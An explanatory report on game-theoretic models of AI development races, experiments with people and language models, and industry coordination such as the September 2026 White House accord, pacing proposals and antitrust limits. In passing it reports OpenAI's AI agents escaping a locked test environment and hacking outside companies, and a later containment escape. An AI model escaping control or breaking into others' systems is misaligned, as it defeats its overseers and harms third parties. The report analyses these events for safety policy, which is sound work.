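A frontier developer is a company that can train AI models at or near the best current capability. An AI catastrophe would hurt all of these companies, but each may gain by getting ahead of the others. Researchers have modelled this conflict as a race since 2013. In most of the models that vary the number of developers, adding one makes a catastrophe more likely. The reason differs between models, and their figures depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

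### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

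Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or full safety if µ/(en) is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each takes less care. This resembles Olson's first reason for expecting large groups to fail, with a share of the danger in place of a share of the benefit.

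If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The lead averages µ/(n + 1), so it tends to shrink as teams are added. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 0.5. Dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the full range of capability when µ is 1, but only a quarter of that range when µ is 4.

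| Teams | µ = 1: nobody knows | µ = 1: each knows its own capability | µ = 1: all public | µ = 4: nobody knows | µ = 4: each knows its own capability | µ = 4: all public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 20% | 34% | 44% |

An extra team lowers the risk in only one situation, when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Weak teams then take the risks, and they are less likely to win against more rivals. The benefit is small, and in the table it disappears by ten teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to merge. When capabilities are public, however, only the gap between the top two teams matters. If the third and fourth teams merged without overtaking the second, the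 danger would stay the same.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge that the winner will give much of the profit to good causes. The pledge makes losing less painful, so teams take more care. Extra competitors make the race more dangerous, which makes firms more willing to sign. With µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, two firms would pledge all of the profit only if they clearly preferred the good causes to a rival's victory, while five firms would do so even if they somewhat preferred the rival's victory. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the Texas oil fields show how easily a single refusal can block such an arrangement.

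*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own earnings. In a short race where they move 1.5 times as fast, two developers would both do better with safe development once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent, but the unsafe strategy keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78 percent. With more developers, this conflict persists at even higher risks, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, who then wins.

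### What a new developer brings to the race

Adding a developer can split an industry into smaller firms or enlarge it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

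The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below that number, they expect to gain from achieving it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Merging companies improves outcomes in some environments but not all, and a cautious public developer that enters the race can also improve them.

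Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that every new developer brings its own computing power. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to models already in use. With Gan's figures, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the danger.

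A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize of 3B for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

A developer will accept another month of delay if this lowers the hazard, or accumulated danger, by at least

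nr + κ(n − 1)π

Here r is the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ is 7.5 percent and measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, 3/(3 + n). The first term rises with n because each developer ignores the harm its own haste may do to the others. The second rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, the industry takes the danger to every developer into account and no developer can improve its odds of winning the prize by going faster, so the required reduction is only r.

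| Developers | Hazard reduction needed per month of delay | Computing power put into capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

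Adding a third developer makes the biggest difference, while adding a fifth makes none, because with four, developers already put 95 percent into capability research and the remaining 5 percent into safety.

The number of developers would matter little with either the prize or the shared danger alone. Without the prize, the required reduction would be only 0.5 percent for two developers and 0.75 percent for three. If instead each developer fully counted the danger that its own research adds, the reduction would be about 2.5 percent for two, 2.75 percent for three and 2.7 percent for four. The two effects multiply each other because a developer that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to everything it can gain from speed.

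### How far to trust Gan's numbers

The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research, and set κ so that this was their best choice. The row for three developers therefore reflects these assumptions, and only the other rows are results.

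Those results are sensitive to κ. If a head start counted half as much, three developers would put 8 percent into capability research and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two developers face in the table. If it counted twice as much, three would race as hard as four or five do. Gan also tried a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Three racing developers then face a 25 percent chance, and a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

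A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete halt, though takeoff still ends after 69 months because computing power doubles every six months. The model understates the losses from so long a wait. It discounts the future by only 3 percent a year, and it leaves out developers' earnings from customers in the meantime and customers' gains from better models. A rule limited to 12 months of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

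The main version also assumes that each developer poses less danger when another joins, so that a given research share is equally dangerous whatever the size of the industry. This isolates the effect on incentives, but a company that builds its own frontier models presumably adds some danger. Gan therefore tried a variant in which each developer adds a fixed amount. The hazard reduction needed per month is then 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. From the fourth developer on, each newcomer makes the others slow down, because each developer has a smaller chance of the prize and relatively more to lose if its existing business is destroyed. The total danger still rises because more developers add to it. Interpolating between Gan's published cases gives a chance of catastrophe of roughly 56 percent with two developers, 75 percent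 with three, 83 percent with four and 87 percent with five.

In both versions, adding developers increases the danger, but the reason is different in the variant. If each company adds its own danger, persuading four to slow down may be no harder than persuading three, although there is more danger to remove.

### Open source, lone restraint and the White House accord

In Gan's model, publishing research can also slow the race, as a common rule does. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all share one frontier and nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help to win the prize. One developer's research would move everybody forward by the same small amount and add a proportionately small danger. So each developer would make the same trade-off between speed and danger that a common rule sets, however many developers there were.

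Real open-source releases fall short of this ideal. Companies publish after a delay, which restores part of the head start, and they keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count harm by people who misuse what developers publish.

One developer that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule does. If one of three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Leading by example works best in a pair, and in larger groups rivals may even speed up. With n developers, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times B, which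 is 0 for two developers, 3B for three and 8B for four. With a prize of 3B, a pair would reinforce each other's restraint, a group of three would hardly react, and members of a group of four would speed up if they weren't already at full speed.

Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. The accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety work, though developers would offset part of the gain by racing faster. If all three developers put 25 percent of their computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, their capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That risk is far above the 4 percent that the same safety effort gives under a common rule, but it is about as good as having two developers instead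 of three. The model doesn't include the audits, so it doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous system before its release.

### Two firms that hold back without a government

Pacing means limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety work advances by itself at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

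Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced and by 10 percent if they kept pace with safety work. If the danger from racing is constant, both firms are better off pacing when that danger exceeds 10 percent a year. But each firm still has to expect the other to hold back. In the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, where firms respond only to the current state of capabilities and safety, low danger leads to racing and high danger to pacing. In between, either can happen, and the firms may race just because each expects the other to. Faster safety work, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier, but racing is still possible even when safety work advances almost as quickly as the firms can.

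If a firm falls behind while its rival is pacing, it races until it catches up, so a leader can't count on keeping its lead. This deters cheating only if the other firm notices in time. AI companies often have more capable models internally than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability for a fixed period before deploying it. The longer the period, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. The petrol stations described earlier face the same problem when rivals are slow to react to a price cut.

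The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether three or five could pace themselves. Experiments with repeated games suggest that larger groups would find this harder, particularly in the middle range, where the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a two-sided race. It assumes that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically. The shared danger then doesn't affect either side's decision, and the fear of coming second makes both cut back on safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have more reason for restraint because the one that falls behind still earns a profit, which a disaster would take away. That assumption seems to fit competing companies better, while the assumption that the winner dominates may fit governments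 that regard AI as a matter of national survival.

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled two firms that can't restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can't push the technology past a certain limit. Beyond that limit, a firm left racing alone would rather stop too, so the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

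Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument also works for more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it. The limit can still rise as firms are added. In one of their examples, firms compete for a prize that is divided according to how advanced each firm's technology is. Extending the example to larger groups, with values they use for two firms, makes the limit 14 percent higher for three firms than for two, and another 5 percent higher for four. A firm in a larger group starts with a smaller share and has more to take from others.

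If firms learn too late that a rival has stopped, the limit can disappear and both may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each suspects that the other would never stop. When trust is low, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse by tempting each to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh study trust only between two firms, but trust would probably be lower in a larger group, where a firm has to trust all of its rivals.

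Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, whereas in these models transparency mostly helps. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only make a team less careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so a firm that sees its rival slow down can safely do the same. Companies that release new AI models every few months are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

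### Race experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people raced in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the session.

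Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. The state of the race seemed to matter more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in an exploratory analysis, after the effects they had predicted failed to appear. The tendency to follow a rival's choice matches the conditional cooperation found in other experiments. But an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would gamble with a danger that everybody shares.

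Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave a version of this game to language models and extended it to groups of three, four and five. The table shows how often two OpenAI models chose unsafe development:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

There is no steady trend as groups get larger, and even a clear one would have been hard to interpret because the payoffs changed with the number of players. If everybody plays safe, each player earns 0.33 a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.20 a round in a group of five. Pham and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences in results to group size.

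The share of unsafe choices depended far more on the model than on the number of players. In two-player races, that share in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and was 56 percent for people. Telling a model to act for a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its share by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is unclear how well the models followed the game. A smaller model that Pham and colleagues tested separately remembered the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. These experiments provide a good deal of evidence about the effects of competitive pressure and prompts, but almost none about the effect of the number of developers.

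### Whose mistakes count, and who can enter

The models aggregate risk across developers differently. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, and Fudenberg and Koh count only how advanced the leading firm is. In Gan's model, the dangers from all developers add up, and one failure ruins everybody. If only the leader can cause a catastrophe, an extra developer matters because it puts pressure on the leader, but if any developer can cause one, even a developer with no hope of winning adds to the danger. The second assumption seems to fit accidents with powerful models better, since a company can lose control of a model without being in first place.

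None of these three models lets one developer's safety discovery protect the others. Safety methods can be a best-effort good, like the vaccine in the earlier example, and more developers might then find a better method or find one sooner. Because the models leave this out, they probably make extra developers look somewhat worse than they are. The size of this error depends on whether companies share what they learn about safety and whether their rivals have time to use it.

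Gan treats all developers as equal but acknowledges that differences between them could change the results. Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities differ and find that, when capabilities are public, a team with a big lead can be careful and still win. Concentration can matter more than the number of firms, as it did in the oil fields. A race with two close rivals and three distant followers may therefore behave more like a race of two than one of five, except that the followers can still cause accidents.

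In most of the models, safety work slows developers down. But some safety work also makes products more reliable, which customers pay for, so the conflict between safety and speed may be milder than the models imply. Gan's model instead understates the conflict, because it gives no value to serving customers. A developer free to choose its safety effort would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research. Gan avoids this by fixing the effort at 5 percent, so the model can't show how much safety work competing companies would choose to do.

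The formal results for different numbers of developers also assume that the number is fixed. But the prize that tempts members of an agreement to cheat also tempts outsiders to enter, and a long slowdown gives them time to catch up. Gan's 6 percent chance of catastrophe under a common rule therefore applies only if nobody outside the rule can reach the frontier during the 69 months that takeoff would last.

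## Which AI developers would have to agree, and what they have agreed so far

How many AI developers have to agree depends on what they are trying to do. A single company can publish a safety method, and its rivals can start using it the next day. A slowdown needs much broader agreement, because any capable developer that doesn't join can overtake the rest. In September 2026 the leading American companies signed an accord on audits less than three weeks after a public proposal, but by early December they had not agreed on how fast to develop AI.

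### Who counts as a party

Most counts start with four American companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) as the four biggest AI labs. Meta, which also trains large models, makes five. The next tier includes Microsoft and Amazon, which have the money and data centres to compete, and younger firms such as Thinking Machines. Adding three Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, brings the number to eleven, and the list could easily be longer. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

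Any number of companies can share safety findings. A company that adopts a rival's published method takes nothing from the rival, so the companies sharing findings can welcome everyone, like Olson's firms lobbying for a tariff. The main exception is research that also makes models more capable, because companies have a commercial reason to keep it to themselves.

A few companies can start using common tests, which become more useful as others join. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. But if any developer can cause a catastrophe, one that skips the tests puts everyone at risk. That developer may also win customers from a rival that spends an extra month on testing.

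If the members of a pacing agreement slow down and everyone else carries on as before, the outsiders will reach any given level of capability when they would have anyway. The members can therefore delay that level by at most their lead over the fastest outsider. The table assumes that the next tier is 4 months behind the leaders, the Chinese developers 8 months and everyone else 24 months. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

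| Who slows down | Companies | Longest possible postponement |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 1 | None |
| All five leaders | 5 | 4 months |
| Leaders and next tier | 8 | 8 months |
| Leaders, next tier and Chinese developers | 11 | 24 months |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones. On the assumed figures, a year's delay would therefore require companies in both countries to agree.

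The limit is looser if outsiders make progress partly by copying the leaders. If members drop to half speed and this slows the outsiders to three quarters of theirs, a lead of 4 months lasts 16 months and gives the members 8 extra months. But a slowdown may also attract investment to the outsiders, because they now have a chance of winning.

Chip suppliers and governments can change the number of developers whose consent matters. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, could hold outsiders back by refusing to sell to them, but it has little reason to turn away customers. A government can use export controls to force Nvidia to refuse those sales, which widens the lead that pacing depends on. A government can also bind every company in its territory without each one's consent, much as Oklahoma's rules let a majority of oil firms bind the rest. In principle, an agreement covering eleven companies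 in two countries could then need the consent of only the two governments, although neither government can outvote the other.

### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five conditions that make rival AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Their analysis starts with two companies, each of which can develop AI carefully or carelessly. Let a be a company's payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, it does better to be careful when

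pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Askell and colleagues name one condition for each of these quantities. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (high trust, or high p), gain a lot when both are careful (shared upside, or high a), and lose little by being the only careful one (low exposure, or b not too low). It also helps if a careless company gains little from the other's care (low advantage, or low c) and if both suffer when neither is careful (shared downside, or low d).

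Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless, and if only one is careful, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. A company should then be careful if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will be. If the payoff for being the only careless one rises from 8 to 11, a company does better by being careless, however much it trusts the other. When one careless company can spoil the result for everyone, the trust required rises with the number of companies, as in the weakest-effort experiments. With the original payoffs and independent decisions, a company must be 79 percent sure of each rival in a group of four, and 87 percent sure in a group of six.

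Shared downside looks stronger now than in 2019. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. An accident like this can bring a crackdown on the whole industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders has already pushed to make the most advanced AI illegal. Shared upside also seems to hold, at least according to the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest.

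Exposure and advantage depend on what the companies are agreeing to do. A company that hires an auditor when its rivals don't loses some money and staff time, but one that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and investors. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the frontrunners are close together, because a little carelessness can then change who is ahead. They also noted that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, with fewer chances to retaliate or build trust. AI that speeds up AI research makes such rapid progress more likely. But in a race with no finishing line, a company can recover from a lost year, and late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers because they can build on the pioneers' research.

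Trust is probably the weakest of the five conditions. Companies can't see each other's unreleased models, and their leaders have feuded for years. On the day of the September accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Distrust matters less for audits, since a company loses little by keeping its word when others don't. Pacing lacks three of the conditions: trust, low exposure and low advantage.

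### From a petition to a set of deadlines

Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development in June 2026. In July, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. At one count it had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

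The statement did not commit any company to slowing down, or even to helping with the tools. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed it to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others do too. The group experiments described earlier suggest that this can matter a good deal, since people often hold back only because they doubt each other. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

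On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that companies don't have to take the steps strictly in order.

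Within nine hours, the leaders of the other three big labs had endorsed the essay. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. At that point only Anthropic had made a binding commitment, and only to the first step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman soon promised OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis had accepted no specific obligation.

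The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. (President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the accord's main architect. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

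The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

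The accord created no legal duty and set no penalties or dates, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also spoke of a committee to oversee the industry, but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force.

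Opinions differed on how much the companies had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as a positive step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

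Askell and colleagues compare two older schemes of self-regulation. In the American nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice, while the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions. So far the accord looks more like Responsible Care, though its signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

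In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors by themselves, and would pace frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic says it has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, but the proposals will not bind other companies unless Congress passes them.

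The accord's signatories accepted their first deadlines on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The White House says each will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee by that date to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

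These promises are more specific than September's, and outsiders can check some of them, such as whether a company has an auditor by New Year. But they are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could meet every deadline without slowing down.

### Could four leaders settle it?

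Five months before Amodei's first essay, the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) whether coordination was as hard as people assumed. Grace observes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk while racing to build it, and asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four talked and decided on one. Grace reasons that they are rich, powerful and clever, and could presumably win over the other people they needed and work out verification and policing. Grace accepts that China's leader is one of those people, but asks why the Americans couldn't contact him and offer him something he wants.

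Grace's argument is useful because people often treat a race as something no one can control. Four companies are few enough for each to talk to all the others, and the September endorsements showed how quickly these four could take the same public position. Companies can also pause on their own. OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-ins, and paused again in September after a model escaped containment. But pausing to fix your own failure is a different choice from giving up a lead for the common good. And although the four agree that frontier development needs pacing, they have not announced a joint limit.

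One objection is that outsiders would catch up. On the arithmetic above, the four could delay dangerous capabilities only by their lead over the fastest company that didn't join, which might well be Meta. Grace would presumably reply that the four could bring Meta in, and Zuckerberg's role in the accord suggests that Meta is at least willing to talk. But each additional company could hold out for better terms. A pause of a few months to fix a known problem needs far fewer companies than a slowdown lasting years.

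The objection that China is absent is harder to answer. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September, and Sacks and others argued that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Grace is right that the two sides can talk. Xi was in Washington that month, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would require very little of either government.

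Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, just as Cold War treaties capped missiles without removing either side's deterrent. That is persuasive if both sides slow down, but if only one does, even a modest difference in speed adds up over time.

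The profits at stake also discourage restraint. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to AI. In September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Berkowitz suggests that restraint might only make historic riches slightly smaller, and Altman did postpone OpenAI's stock-market listing, citing safety work. Each company would also lose less from a joint slowdown than from slowing alone, because its rivals wouldn't pull ahead. Still, investors who have paid for rapid growth may not accept even a shared delay, and Grace's four leaders have to answer to them.

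Some critics suspect the leading developers of protecting themselves. The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that the company calling for a slower race is the one winning it. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their proposal would otherwise look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

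Amodei answers that Anthropic has gone first. In its "race to the top", the company adopts a safety practice, publicises it and lets job candidates and customers press rivals to match it. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The example of embedded evaluators supports his argument, since OpenAI promised to match them within days. But it doesn't fully meet Sacks's challenge, because hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

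Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on what it requires. Expensive audits burden small companies most and may keep them out. A limit on development speed that applies only at the frontier has the opposite effect, because it gives followers time to catch up. If the limit also applies to followers, it may preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. Karpf's objection is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules alone, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

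### Small numbers and small demands

Olson's theory suggests that a handful of companies should find it easy to agree. The speed of their negotiations so far supports this. Four leaders endorsed the same essay in nine hours, and the accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. Hundreds of companies could hardly have agreed so fast.

The developers' agreements so far fit the treaty models better, in which a coalition can grow by asking less of its members. Six companies accepted audits that carry no penalties. Two, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give evaluators the same access as an employee. No group of companies has announced a limit on how fast its members develop AI. The six oil firms at the Yates field did restrict their output, but a few of them bore much of the damage from pumping too fast, whereas an AI company that races bears only part of the danger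 it creates.

This is a single episode, and the number of companies and the demands on them weren't the only influences on it. A summer of alarming accidents had frightened the public, Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and the president had invited the companies to lunch. Any of these might have produced an undemanding accord, whether among six companies or twelve. Small demands also don't explain why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out, since joining would apparently have required little of them.

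The lack of a speed limit doesn't prove that the companies were unwilling, either. Amodei's September essay warned that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Both can be right. A company can hire auditors or slow its own research whenever it likes, but promising a competitor to do so raises separate legal questions.

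## Antitrust law and verification: the costs of a safety agreement among AI developers

Antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States, limits what rival companies may promise each other. Agreements among the few firms that lead a market draw the most suspicion, and a slowdown in AI development needs those firms to take part. A price cartel lasts longer when it has few members, when they share figures that reveal cheating, and when they can punish whoever cheats. An agreement to slow AI development would need the same features.

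Suppose companies with a fifth of the customers agree to release new models more slowly. Their customers can switch to another company, so the agreement does little harm to competition, but it also does little for safety because the other companies don't slow down. If companies with nine tenths of the customers agree, the slowdown has a chance of improving safety, but a court has much more reason to object because most customers have no better alternative.

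### How a court would judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must show that the companies made an agreement, so a company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't violate Section 1. The agreement must also restrain trade, for instance by limiting what the companies sell or when they release it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means that the court won't consider any justification.

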